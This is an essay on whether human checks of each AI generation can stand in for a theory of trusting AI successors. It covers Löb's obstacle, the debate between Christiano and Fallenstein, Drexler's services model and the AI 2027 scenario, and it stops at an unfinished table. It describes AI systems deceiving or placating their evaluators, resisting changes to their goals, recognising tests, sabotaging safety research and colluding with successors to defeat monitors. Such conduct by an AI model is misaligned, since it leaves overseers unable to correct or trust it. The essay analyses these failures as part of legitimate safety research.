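# Human checks on each new AI generation as a substitute for a theory of trusting successors

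## The problem of trusting a successor, and the reply that humans can check each one

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at that work than the last. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that such a process could feed on itself, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Each version is a generation, and its successor is the more capable version that comes next. The builder of a successor, whether a team of engineers or an earlier AI system, has to decide whether to switch it on. The builder would like to have successor trust, a justified belief that the new system will act well, including in situations the builder cannot foresee.

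Researchers centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hold that a mathematical theory of trusting successors should come before AI that can improve itself. Their best-known result is that, in the simplest formal design, an agent that requires proof before approving a successor cannot approve one that reasons from the same axioms as itself.

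A common reply is that nobody needs a theory of trusting successors. If capability rises in small steps, and humans or tools they already trust examine each generation before it builds the next, then trust can come from outside the chain of AIs. Much practical policy depends on whether this is right. If it is, AI companies need careful tests and the time to run them, but if it is wrong, a long run of passed tests may be poor evidence about the generation that matters most.

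### Approving a design without predicting its actions

People ordinarily trust a machine by working out what it will do. The engineer who signs off a lift knows where it will stop for every button. A builder cannot do this with a system smarter than itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, explains that a builder that could check what its successor would do in every scenario would already know all of the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any way. Soares and Fallenstein trace this observation to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who stressed in 1993 how hard it is for people to predict agents more intelligent than they are. Builders must therefore usually approve a design without knowing exactly what it will do, which is called Vinge's principle.

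This is less difficult than it sounds, because people have already done it. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would play or how Kasparov would answer them. But they knew how the program searched through the tree of possible moves and replies, which gave them good grounds for the abstract belief that it was trying to win and was competent at it.

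Deep Blue's programmers had an easier problem, though. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed definition of winning, the program could only choose moves, and a mistake about it would have lost them only a chess match. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a "smart" military drone, which engineers might verify against a list of rules of engagement using existing techniques, with an artificial general that runs a whole war. The general has far more autonomy and far more room for clever strategies that its designers never imagined. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of "searches the game tree in order to win" would be for such a system, or how anyone would identify it from the design.

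Reasoning about systems whose exact outputs the reasoner cannot predict, as in the Deep Blue example, is called Vingean reflection. In their 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares apply it to the first agent in a self-improving series, which must reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is. The standard model of rational choice doesn't help much here. It tells an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taken literally, this would require an agent considering whether to build a successor to work out what the successor would choose, which Vinge's principle rules out. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turn to a different model, in which agents use formal proofs.

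### Agents that act only on proofs

The model comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which grew out of workshops at MIRI, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A tiling agent's way of making decisions leads it to approve building agents very like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Take an agent A1 that has a goal G and can build another agent, A0. Both reason in a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms together with rules of proof, strong enough to do arithmetic. A0 is cautious by construction: it performs an action b only after it has found a proof in T that doing b achieves G. (The paper also allows actions that change nothing of importance.) Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". A1 can read A0's design, so A1 knows the following about every action b open to A0:

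A0 does b → □(b achieves G)

The statement respects Vinge's principle, since A1 has no idea which action A0 will take and makes a claim about all of them at once. But A1 wants to know something slightly different, namely that if A0 does b, then b really does achieve G. To get there, A1 has to believe that whatever A0 proves is true:

□φ → φ, for every statement φ

This step looks trivial to a human onlooker, because T's axioms are true and its rules are sound, so its theorems are true. But A1 also reasons in T, so T itself would have to prove that T's proofs are reliable. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that rules this out if T is consistent. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "□φ → φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. A theory that proved "□φ → φ" for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including contradictions.

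The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ", which can be written for any φ. Suppose T had a proof of L. T could then also prove that this proof exists, and combining the two would prove φ. T can itself prove that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. Now assume T can also prove that if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true. T can then prove that if L has a proof, φ is true. That is what L states, so T proves L, and therefore also proves φ. When φ is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

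To trust its successor, A1 might reason that the successor thinks as A1 does, that A1's own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound too. In formal logic, this reasoning leads to inconsistency, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

A1 can still trust a weaker successor. A theory can prove things about the reliability of another theory with fewer axioms, so A1 may build an A0 that has given up some of A1's axioms. A0 may then build something weaker still, and so on until the axioms run out. Even if the first agent has an infinite hierarchy of theories to descend through, any descending path through it is finite. Each step down also loses mathematical ability, so a series of agents that was supposed to grow more capable would get worse at mathematics with each generation. One example is a puzzle about a tree-shaped hydra that grows new heads whenever a player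 cuts one off. For any particular height of hydra, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove that every way of cutting eventually kills it. It cannot prove this for all heights at once, but a theory that adds trust in Peano arithmetic's proofs can.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle. One replaces the descending sequence of theories with an endless sequence of theories of equal strength, in which each theory trusts the next on a condition that it can verify case by case but never in general. The construction is consistent, but its agents come to believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Another adds an unknown whole number k to the theory. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps, provided k is above zero. Seen from outside, k can be as large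 as anyone likes, so the chain can be as long as anyone likes. It is unclear what k would mean to an agent that held these beliefs. Neither construction looks like a mind anyone would want to build, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer them only as evidence that the obstacle is not absolute.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also do not think the difficulty will block AI. The worry is that a system could build a successor it has no good reason to trust, which Löb's theorem does not prevent.

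No existing AI system makes decisions by formal proof, which raises the question of how much results about proof-bound agents should count. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the Vingean reflection paper, calls it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the model as the best one available for abstract reasoning about successors. Soares and Fallenstein add that people often turn to formal logic when they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and that a self-improving system might do the same before modifying itself. They also report that many of the obstacles carry over to early logics that use probabilities instead of proofs. This second point is the stronger one, although those logics were themselves toy models.

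Later work has continued the proof-based approach, but the underlying difficulty remains. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a reflection principle, a rule linking what a logic can prove about itself to what is true, in the theorem-proving program HOL4. They still needed an assumption from outside the logic to show within it that the logic is sound, and they say some such assumption is unavoidable. Abram Demski, a researcher in the same tradition, has since worked on trust between agents in less rigid settings.

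### The reply and its four conditions

Fallenstein and Kumar's extra assumption points to the gap that the reply exploits. A1 can't vouch for T from inside T, but mathematicians vouch for Peano arithmetic every day, from outside. If people can examine A0 and satisfy themselves that it is sound, it may not matter whether A1 could ever have done so. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2013 results at MIRI's workshops, later wrote an essay on how much of this problem the builders of AI need to solve in advance. In its general form the reply runs as follows:

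1. **Small steps.** Each generation is only a little more capable than the one before it.
2. **A judge who can tell.** Humans, or tools they already trust, check each new generation, and they can tell a good one from a bad one.
3. **Power to stop.** If a generation fails its check, the judges can refuse it, and the refusal holds.
4. **A trustworthy starting point.** The first generation, and the people and tools that begin the checking, are themselves sound.
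5. **Conclusion.** Therefore every generation that goes into use is good, and no agent in the chain needs a general theory of successor trust.

The argument is a kind of mathematical induction. The starting point is the first case, and the other three conditions ensure that if one generation is good, the next is too. Small steps help the judge, because someone who understands the present generation well has a fair chance of understanding a slightly better one. If any condition fails, the conclusion no longer follows, though the outcome might still be fine by luck.

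Human checks are also fallible, so confidence falls with each step in the chain, unlike in a mathematical induction. If each step has an independent 1% chance that a bad successor gets through, the chance that at least one gets through over fifty steps is about 40%. The reply therefore needs checks that are very reliable, few in number, or able to catch at a later step what they missed at an earlier one.

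Vinge's principle applies to human judges as much as to A1, since they can't list what the new system will do in every situation either. They can watch a sample of its behaviour and study its design for reasons to expect similar behaviour in other situations. Soares and Fallenstein think that even extensive testing, combined with a gut feeling that the system will go on working outside the test, is insufficient because the stakes are so high. They want a formal understanding of why the system should behave well. The reply's defenders have to hold that something short of this is enough when the steps are small.

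Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of an October 2013 discussion between MIRI staff and several sceptics of its programme, records an early version of that disagreement. Yudkowsky said that if items really were independent draws from one distribution, he would trust the thousand-and-first after a thousand successes. But he objected that ten thousand trials in simulation and one in the real world are not draws from the same distribution. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that a system would suddenly propose something disastrous after ten thousand good decisions. He thought a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before, with no robustness to new circumstances, would not function very well, let alone become dangerous. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was sceptical that a system with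 opaque, statistically trained parts would necessarily be dangerous, since a capable AI could understand such a part and its limitations.

Both sides argued from thought experiments. Steinhardt's point is strongest when competence and good behaviour fail together, because a system that can't cope with novelty will blunder and a judge will notice. The point is weaker for a system that copes very well with novelty while pursuing the wrong goal, and robustness makes that case worse.

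What would it look like for each condition to fail?

The small-steps approach fails when the system changes abruptly between checks, perhaps because of a large increase in computing power or a self-modification that alters how it makes all later ones. Yudkowsky told the meeting that each self-modification is a potentially critical failure, because changing the code is unlike learning a new fact within a fixed set of algorithms. He also expected that running at superhuman level would shift conditions nobody had been able to vary before. The judges' extensive evidence would then describe a system that no longer exists.

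The judge fails when a bad generation passes, which can happen without any deceit. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The output was right on the test bench but would presumably have stopped in a room without computers. A judge may also fail to understand a solution in plain view. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to a person from the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner without the physics needed to see what it was for. The worst case is a system that behaves well because it is being examined. Soares and Fallenstein warn that punishing an agent for trying to seize control of its reward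 could merely teach it to placate its programmers until it no longer had to.

Humans' power to stop a new AI system can fail because of the system or because of the humans. Soares and Fallenstein observe that correcting an AI system today means shutting it down and editing its source code. A much more capable system could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create further agents, leaving its programmers' control in doubt. They add that most goals give an agent some reason to resist changes to those goals. On the human side, the judges may reach the right verdict but nobody may act on it, for example because a rival is about to release something similar.

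A flaw in the first generation is the hardest to notice. If its judges don't know to look for the flaw and then use that generation as the standard for the next, every later check might work as intended and still let the flaw through. Soares and Fallenstein think people may well build a generally intelligent system that then creates a superintelligent one. They argue that everything would then depend on how correctly the original system reasons about its own modifications.

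The phrase "tools they already trust" in the second condition matters because human judgement alone is no longer enough once people can't follow what they are examining. Trusted tools could in principle extend the checks much further, since each accepted generation might help judge the next. But people need grounds for trusting a tool, and how hard those are to establish depends on the kind of tool.

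Checking is easiest when the thing to be checked is a formal proof, because the checker can be far simpler than whatever produced the proof. Yudkowsky remarked in the 2013 discussion that if one part of a system only has to supply valid proofs, it doesn't matter where the proofs come from, as long as their producer isn't a hostile superintelligence capable of breaking out of its confinement. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a similar approach for software that rewrites itself, in which every modification must carry a proof so that one can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. This approach is limited to properties that people know how to state formally. A proof can show that a program never writes to a certain file, but nobody has a formal definition of "acts well in situations its builder did not foresee" that a proof could use.

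A general AI system that reads its successor's behaviour and gives an opinion on it is a very different tool. Soares and Fallenstein accept that people could delegate much of the work of designing safer systems to early smarter-than-human ones, if they can sufficiently trust those systems' research. They exclude work on making agents tolerant of their designers' errors, because no one can safely delegate it to a highly intelligent agent that has incentives to deceive its programmers. Judging a successor seems to belong with the excluded work. If generation five examines generation six and humans act on its report, the humans need reason to believe that generation five judges honestly and well in a case they can't fully assess. This belief is much like the one A1 wanted to have about A0.

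## The first dispute: billions of self-modifications or a few dozen checked versions

Because human checks are fallible, the reply's prospects depend heavily on how many checks a series of AIs would need. Researchers disagreed about this number early on. In late 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued in a post called *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that theoretical discoveries often come much later than they could have, and that MIRI's research had turned up many easy ones. Jacob Steinhardt disagreed in the comments. His exchange with Benja Fallenstein, one of the researchers who worked on Vingean reflection, turned into an argument about whether the Löbian obstacle matters for real AI.

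### The millionth AI

Steinhardt thought MIRI had not considered the problem concretely enough. People predict their own future behaviour fairly well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs should be different. Computer scientists routinely prove facts about how programs behave, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure that settles such questions for every program. He wrote that if MIRI expected such problems to trouble a human-level AI, it should explain why existing tools would not be enough.

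Fallenstein considered the second example a poor one, because Rice's theorem does not stop anyone from proving things about useful classes of programs, and MIRI had never claimed that it did. To find where they disagreed, Fallenstein proposed a thought experiment. A copy of Steinhardt's brain, running on a computer, tries to become superintelligent with its values intact by making billions of mostly small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected that the copy would either end up broken or with very different values, or think hard about how much confidence each change required, find that ordinary human reasoning couldn't provide it, and stop well short of a billion changes. For most of the changes, Fallenstein knew of no way for a human to become confident enough except formally verified proof.

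Steinhardt answered by proposing a program that stores a description of the world and repeatedly chooses an action, updates the description and calculates a score. The program improves itself by replacing the part that chooses actions. Before it accepts a replacement, it must verify that from some point onwards the new version will always score higher than the old one would have. This may be impossible to verify for an arbitrary replacement, but the program can choose replacements that are easy to reason about. For example, it could sort all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, and assume that one group can lead to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. This overestimates what can happen, so any guarantee that holds under it also holds in the original model. A computer can check a finite system like this. Alternatively, the program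 could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. It would then reject some safe changes that cannot be proved safe, but Steinhardt did not think this was much of a restriction.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from requiring a proof with every change. Steinhardt trusts the rule because he believes that if a change has a proof of safety, it is safe. An AI that reasons in the same proof system can't use that inference about its successor, because of the Löbian obstacle. Reasoning in detail about one program doesn't remove the need for that inference, because the program will build another. The first AI's designers can't inspect the millionth AI, because the 999,999th, which is much smarter than they are, designed it using principles they don't understand. They need a general argument that the millionth AI is safe because it was built by an AI that builds only safe AIs,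 which was itself built by such an AI, and so on back to the first. The first AI isn't smart enough to inspect the millionth either, so it needs the same argument.

Steinhardt did not accept that his design relied on this kind of reasoning. He mainly objected that MIRI's case was very abstract and that he had seen no concrete example of the obstacle getting in the way, while every example he knew from AI and program verification pointed the other way. Fallenstein conceded part of this. Some toy models of logical agents ran into the obstacle, but Fallenstein couldn't describe a real-world general AI that did so, because nobody could describe a real-world general AI.

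By the end of the thread, they had found where they disagreed. Fallenstein did not think ordinary human reasoning runs into the Löbian obstacle, but thought it was not reliable enough for an AI rewriting itself. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he roughly believed some form of reasoning closer to human reasoning than to formal logic would probably be safe enough and would avoid the obstacle.

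Steinhardt made the stronger argument about examples, and a tool like his would work well for any property that people can define on a finite model of the world. It is much less clear how it would help with the cases that worried Fallenstein. One was a distant descendant of today's AI that has solar systems of computing hardware and must not accidentally simulate beings that suffer. Nobody can write down the groups of states that would define that requirement. But nobody has to approve that descendant today either, unless the first AI's designers get only one chance to check and the series then continues without them. Another commenter noted that an agent could avoid proofs altogether by running its proposed successor in simulation and observing what it does. Fallenstein's argument therefore depends on an enormous number of changes that must each be approved with near certainty and without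 much help from observation.

### Ten improvements of 30%

Paul Christiano, who took part in the same thread, attacked that premise in an essay called *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. The essay is undated but probably from the mid-2010s. It is the first post listed on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that made its first AI safety grants in 2015.

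Christiano starts with an AI that shares its builders' values and estimates things as well as they do. If this AI considers building a successor, how good the outcome would be is one more quantity to estimate, and the AI will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it, so it needs no special justification to trust the successor. This assumes a good starting point, which is the fourth condition of the reply, and leaves open whether that AI could ever be confident enough to act. Christiano takes seriously the worry that safe self-improvement might demand so much confidence that careful builders would have to reject most changes, while their competitors moved faster and let their systems' values drift. He also thinks an AI with human-level reasoning could do the work of making its successors reliable, so there is little to gain by doing that work in advance.

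His most important argument concerns the number of changes. He argues that bugs are not catastrophic until AI does most of the work of designing AI, and that after that point, few changes are needed before the system is so much better at designing AI that the original work is obsolete. He treats a 30% gain in efficiency as fairly small for a significant software change, and ten such gains in a row would multiply efficiency by about 13.8. He therefore calls it misleading to talk of "billions" of changes, and suggests that the number is in the "tens" even in the most extreme case.

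A 30% improvement might consist of thousands of small edits, but Christiano replies that developers can save these up and release them as a single package. A team that waits for the full 30% keeps working with the old system, so at worst it runs at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had. This is how he gets a loss below 25%. The real loss should be smaller, because the improvements wouldn't all have been available from the first day. If they arrive at a steady rate, the loss is about 12%. A cautious team could probably accept that unless a rival is very close behind.

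Batching combines thousands of edits into one decision, which still has to be right. Christiano gives several reasons to think it could be. The first is that earlier versions of a system can watch their successors at work and confirm that the changes function as intended. He thinks a successor would find it very hard to hide deception from such an observer, because the observer could monitor even the successor's calculation of when deception would be worthwhile. This argument depends on the observer having access to the successor's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and on how well it can interpret what it sees.

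Christiano adds that when a change brings only a small gain, the original system can oversee the new one from end to end by listening to its arguments and evaluating its finished work. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, covers several methods by which weaker supervisors can check stronger models, but concludes that these defences weaken as capability grows during self-improvement. This concern applies most strongly when the supervisor stays the same while the system improves. Christiano's supervisor improves too, since each version takes over the job from the one before, but people who want to remain the judges do not get 30% better with every release.

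Christiano also argues that the dangerous kind of bug is rare. Software often fails, usually in situations that nobody tested, but most of these failures are visible and builders can repair them. The dangerous bug conceals itself, presumably because the resulting AI wants to hide it. Such a bug must leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it is trying to achieve. Christiano thinks this narrow class is much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Builders can also choose designs that no small mistake would turn into a deceiver, because anything between the intended design and a deceiver would either not work or be obviously malign.

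This argument is persuasive for accidental slips in human-written code, since a random change to a working program is far more likely to break it than to give it a coherent new purpose. It is less persuasive if builders produce a new system by adjusting it until it passes their tests, because that process favours flaws the tests can't detect. Soares and Fallenstein's worry about an agent that learns to placate its programmers is an example. Christiano noted that bugs are hardest to handle in computer security, where attackers search for improbable weaknesses, and that AI design generally has no such adversary. The nearest thing to one is the AI itself, pursuing its goals against its builders' wishes. He did not think this was similar enough to matter, but said he was happy to hear an argument. Much of the later disagreement about human checks depends on whether he was right about this.

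Errors could also accumulate without anyone hiding them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, reports Anthropic's concern that misalignment in today's models could compound through self-improvement loops, and cites research on safety drifting without an adversary. A judge who compares each version only with the one before might accept fifty small shifts that add up to a large one. The obvious remedy is to also compare every version with a fixed standard, but this gets harder as the systems take on work the standard didn't cover.

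Christiano considers the possibility that the first AI's designers leave out some valid pattern of reasoning, so that the AI regards it as a mistake and builds successors that reject it too, making the flaw permanent. He is sceptical, because a system that wants to predict the world accurately will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions, including arithmetic. He adds that people trust themselves to the extent that experience has shown them to be trustworthy, without any axiom telling them to. An AI could likewise treat its own judgement, or a successor's, as strong evidence, like the opinion of a wise colleague, and still revise its view when new information contradicts it. This is a good answer to the worry about reasoning, but it does not carry over to goals. Bad reasoning produces false predictions, which give the system a reason to correct it, but a system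 with the wrong goal can predict everything correctly and never see a sign of the error.

### How reliable each step has to be

How much the count matters is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let each of N steps fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. If this is to be 90%, then

(1 − p)^N = 0.9, so p = 1 − 0.9^(1/N), which is roughly 0.105/N.

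The table applies this to different values of N. The middle column gives the improvement per step if the whole series produced the same 13.8-fold gain as Christiano's ten steps.

| Number of steps | Gain in efficiency per step | Highest failure rate per step for a 90% chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | about 1 in 95 |
| 50 | 5.4% | about 1 in 475 |
| 1 million | 0.00026% | about 1 in 9.5 million |
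| 1 billion | 0.00000026% | about 1 in 9.5 billion |

Careful engineering might achieve reliability like that in the first two rows, but a person could not reach the levels in the last two by looking at a system and thinking about it. If Fallenstein is right about the number of separate decisions, proof looks like the only option. But the middle column shows how odd it would be to make those decisions separately. A builder with a million improvements of three parts in a million each would have strong reason to combine them. By the same arithmetic, fifty-three improvements of 30% each would multiply efficiency about a millionfold.

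Christiano therefore seems right that the number of approvals could be in the tens, provided that someone controls when new versions go into use. If a system modified itself continuously without permission, the number would return to Fallenstein's range. Fallenstein's other point still holds with fewer approvals. After fifty-three such steps, the first designers could inspect the last system no better than they could the millionth, and would have to rely on the checks in between.

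Even one failure in 95 is a demanding standard, yet over ten steps it leaves a 10% chance of disaster, far more than most people would accept if the disaster could be irreversible. A 99% chance of success over ten steps would require a failure rate of about one in a thousand at each. It is also hard to show that a checking process is this reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, an observer would need to see about 300 successes in a row, and nobody will have 300 earlier generations to look back on. Developers could instead plant flaws in systems and count how many their checks catch, but this tests only the kinds of flaw they know how to plant. With ten steps, a low enough failure rate is plausible, but a track record could not establish it.

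This assumes that the steps fail independently, but Christiano points out that failures of related changes are highly correlated, which helps his case. Suppose fifty checks all use one method, which has a 1% chance of being unable to detect some fatal flaw and otherwise catches everything. The whole series then has a 99% chance of going well, rather than the roughly 60% that fifty independent 1% risks would leave. For the same reason, dividing a change into a thousand parts need not make it a thousand times more dangerous.

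Correlation between failures makes a long series of versions less alarming than the simple formula suggests, but it also weakens another of Christiano's arguments. He thinks an unforeseen situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several supervisory systems at once. Three supervisors that each miss a particular flaw 10% of the time will all miss it one time in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spot. Successive versions of an AI, built by similar methods from similar data, are likely to share blind spots, and so are the earlier versions that Christiano wants to use as observers. A shared blind spot would also keep a later step from catching what an earlier one missed. For extra checks to help much, builders would need to make them differ from one another, for example by using tools with different designs and people who don't work for the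 developer.

### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

Steinhardt and Christiano both accept, at least for the sake of argument, that some agent will decide whether to replace itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler questions this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that AI can improve AI without any system modifying itself. As AI advances, he expects people to automate more and more human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, so each advance will speed up the next. His examples from 2017 include programs that searched for better neural network designs, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

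In this account, improvement takes place across a research system in which many specialised tools design components, run tests and monitor products. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", a range of AI systems that each perform some task, including developing new services. Developers do not build their research tools into the products. A translation system, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world but not the ability to design its own successor. Drexler sums this up as "stable systems build stable systems", and considers such products well suited to extensive testing before release.

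This version of the reply relies much less on successor trust. No A1 has to vouch for A0, because the people and tools that examine a product are separate from it. It is also much easier to judge whether a translation system translates well, and does nothing else, than whether a general agent will act well in situations nobody has foreseen. Steinhardt's suggestion that an AI should propose only successors that are easy to verify has a similar aim, which Drexler pursues by limiting what each system is for.

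Drexler also answers the complaint that careful checking must be slow. He distinguishes basic research, such as finding better algorithms and training methods, from the applications that people build from the results. He argues that basic research could be fast, open-ended and recursive without causing trouble, and that careful management belongs with applications, which are outside the research loop. A new training algorithm does nothing until somebody uses it. The distinction is harder to maintain when the building blocks are general-purpose models that can plan and act, because the research loop then produces what needs checking. The research tools also need trustworthy origins, since a flaw in a tool that helps build every product could end up in all of them.

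Some later work supports the separation itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an argument that whatever influences a running AI agent can also reach any controls inside it, so an agent with enough access to its own software could alter its own guardrails. On this argument, the controls have to sit outside the agent, as they do by design in Drexler's arrangement.

People may not keep to this arrangement. Drexler thinks they will have little reason to build agents that transform themselves, because a set of services that can develop new services would already provide everything such agents could offer, and more easily. But this is a forecast about incentives, and a company that finds one general agent cheaper to build or sell than a hundred narrow services would have a reason to build the agent. Drexler also warns that advanced services could make dangerous general agents easier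 to develop, and says that his model mitigates the problem of controlling them but doesn't solve it.

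## The AI 2027 scenario: how the speed of progress sets the number of checks

Christiano's estimate that a series of AIs would need only tens of approvals assumes that developers can save up improvements and take their time over each decision. They might not have that time if progress is fast. In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best humans at every mental task by December. *AI 2027* names each generation of AI and describes who examines it, which makes it a concrete case for working out how many checks would fit.

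The scenario's dates were always uncertain. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to argue about, even if that version is unlikely.

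### Who examines each generation

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which has a model called Agent-0 on the market in late 2025. OpenBrain uses the later generations mainly to speed up its own research.

| Generation | Date in the scenario | Who checks it | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025, public release in early 2026 | Human researchers | Flattery, and some lies in staged tests |
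| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Human safety team | It could escape and copy itself if it tried |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Humans, with Agent-2 reading most of its output | Inconclusive |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Mainly Agent-3, which reports to humans | Warning signs but no proof |
| Agent-5 | November 2027, in one of two endings | Agents 2, 3 and 4 | Nothing, because Agent-4 is colluding with it |

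With Agent-2, it is already hard to say what a check would examine. OpenBrain never finishes training it and updates its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, every day. By the time a safety team finishes a three-week test, the model has changed about twenty times. If each day's version goes straight into use, the number of unexamined changes starts to look more like Fallenstein's than Christiano's, although a company could freeze and test one version a month.

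Human checking stops being effective with Agent-3. Humans need several days to double-check one day of its work, so they hand most of the monitoring to the less capable Agent-2. Agent-3 also reasons in streams of numbers instead of written English, so researchers can no longer simply read its thoughts. Its behaviour is equally consistent with the theories that it has absorbed the company's rules, that it will change when circumstances do, and that it is biding its time. Most people with access accept the first theory because they have no specific evidence for the others.

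Agent-3 has learned to do what looks good to OpenBrain. It is not plotting against anyone, but this is a serious defect in a system whose next job is to judge Agent-4. AI 2027 adds that people would notice such problems much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic, if the first AIs to automate research still thought in mostly faithful English. It also says that no leading company was known to have switched away from English reasoning when the scenario was written. So the failure at Agent-3 depends partly on the speed of progress and partly on a guess about how future models will reason.

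OpenBrain also puts Agent-3 to use before the checks are finished. It has 200,000 copies at work in March, starts work on the model's goals in April, and needs months of testing to learn its strengths and weaknesses. Outside evaluators get a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, one week before its public release in July. The British government's AI Security Institute gets no access, because OpenBrain promised to share models before deployment and defined deployment as release outside the company.

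Agent-4 works against OpenBrain, and it can recognise the tests because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work. Some evidence emerges anyway. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some AI safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage it. Detectors trained on Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, though they are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on, and Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to it. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and humans remain in control.

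The vote is a failure of the power to stop, but it would have been easier to win if the evidence had been better or stopping had meant giving up less. OpenBrain could spend only two months on a check without losing its lead, and nobody could settle the question in that time.

### What slow and fast takeoff measure

People who discuss AI progress usually describe its speed in terms of takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, contrasts two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. In 2018 Christiano proposed a definition based on economic growth instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it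 doubles, and fast if it doesn't.

Even a slow takeoff is very rapid by this definition. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes an example in its discussion. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI went from about 1% to 100% of human output, which together with a little human growth had already doubled the economy. This counts as a slow takeoff, though AI went from about 1% to three-quarters of the economy in five years.

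In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will have radically transformed the world before anyone builds powerful general AI. If so, people would have had a good deal of practice at judging AI by then, which supports the reply that human checks can stand in for a theory of trust.

But the definition doesn't determine how many models people would check along the way. Output depends on how capable a model is, how many copies are running and how many businesses use them. A four-year doubling could come from one model that spreads everywhere or from twenty that replace each other every ten weeks. A company can also keep its best systems to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, and then they barely affect the economy, no matter how many generations there are or how carefully people check each one. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines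 and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could bring about a point of no return before growth accelerates at all. If that is right, the economic test might only give a result after checks have stopped being useful.

### Counting the checks that fit

Two quantities limit the number of checks between today's AI and some much more capable one. The first is the size of the gap in ability, divided by the gain that each generation makes. Nobody can check a generation that nobody builds, and a gap of ten units crossed in steps of five allows two checks. The second is the time available divided by the time that a proper check takes, meaning one long enough to run the tests, understand the results and refuse the model if necessary. The smaller of the two sets the limit:

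number of checks ≤ the smaller of (ability gap ÷ gain per generation) and (time available ÷ time per check)

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the time horizon has to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. According to figures in *AI 2027* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the time horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. At four months each, seven doublings take 28 months. If a company releases a new model every two months and checks each one, it makes fourteen checks, and the time horizon grows by about 40% between checks.

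| Speed of progress | Time for seven doublings | Checks, with a release every two months | Growth in task length between checks | Time per check, if there are still fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
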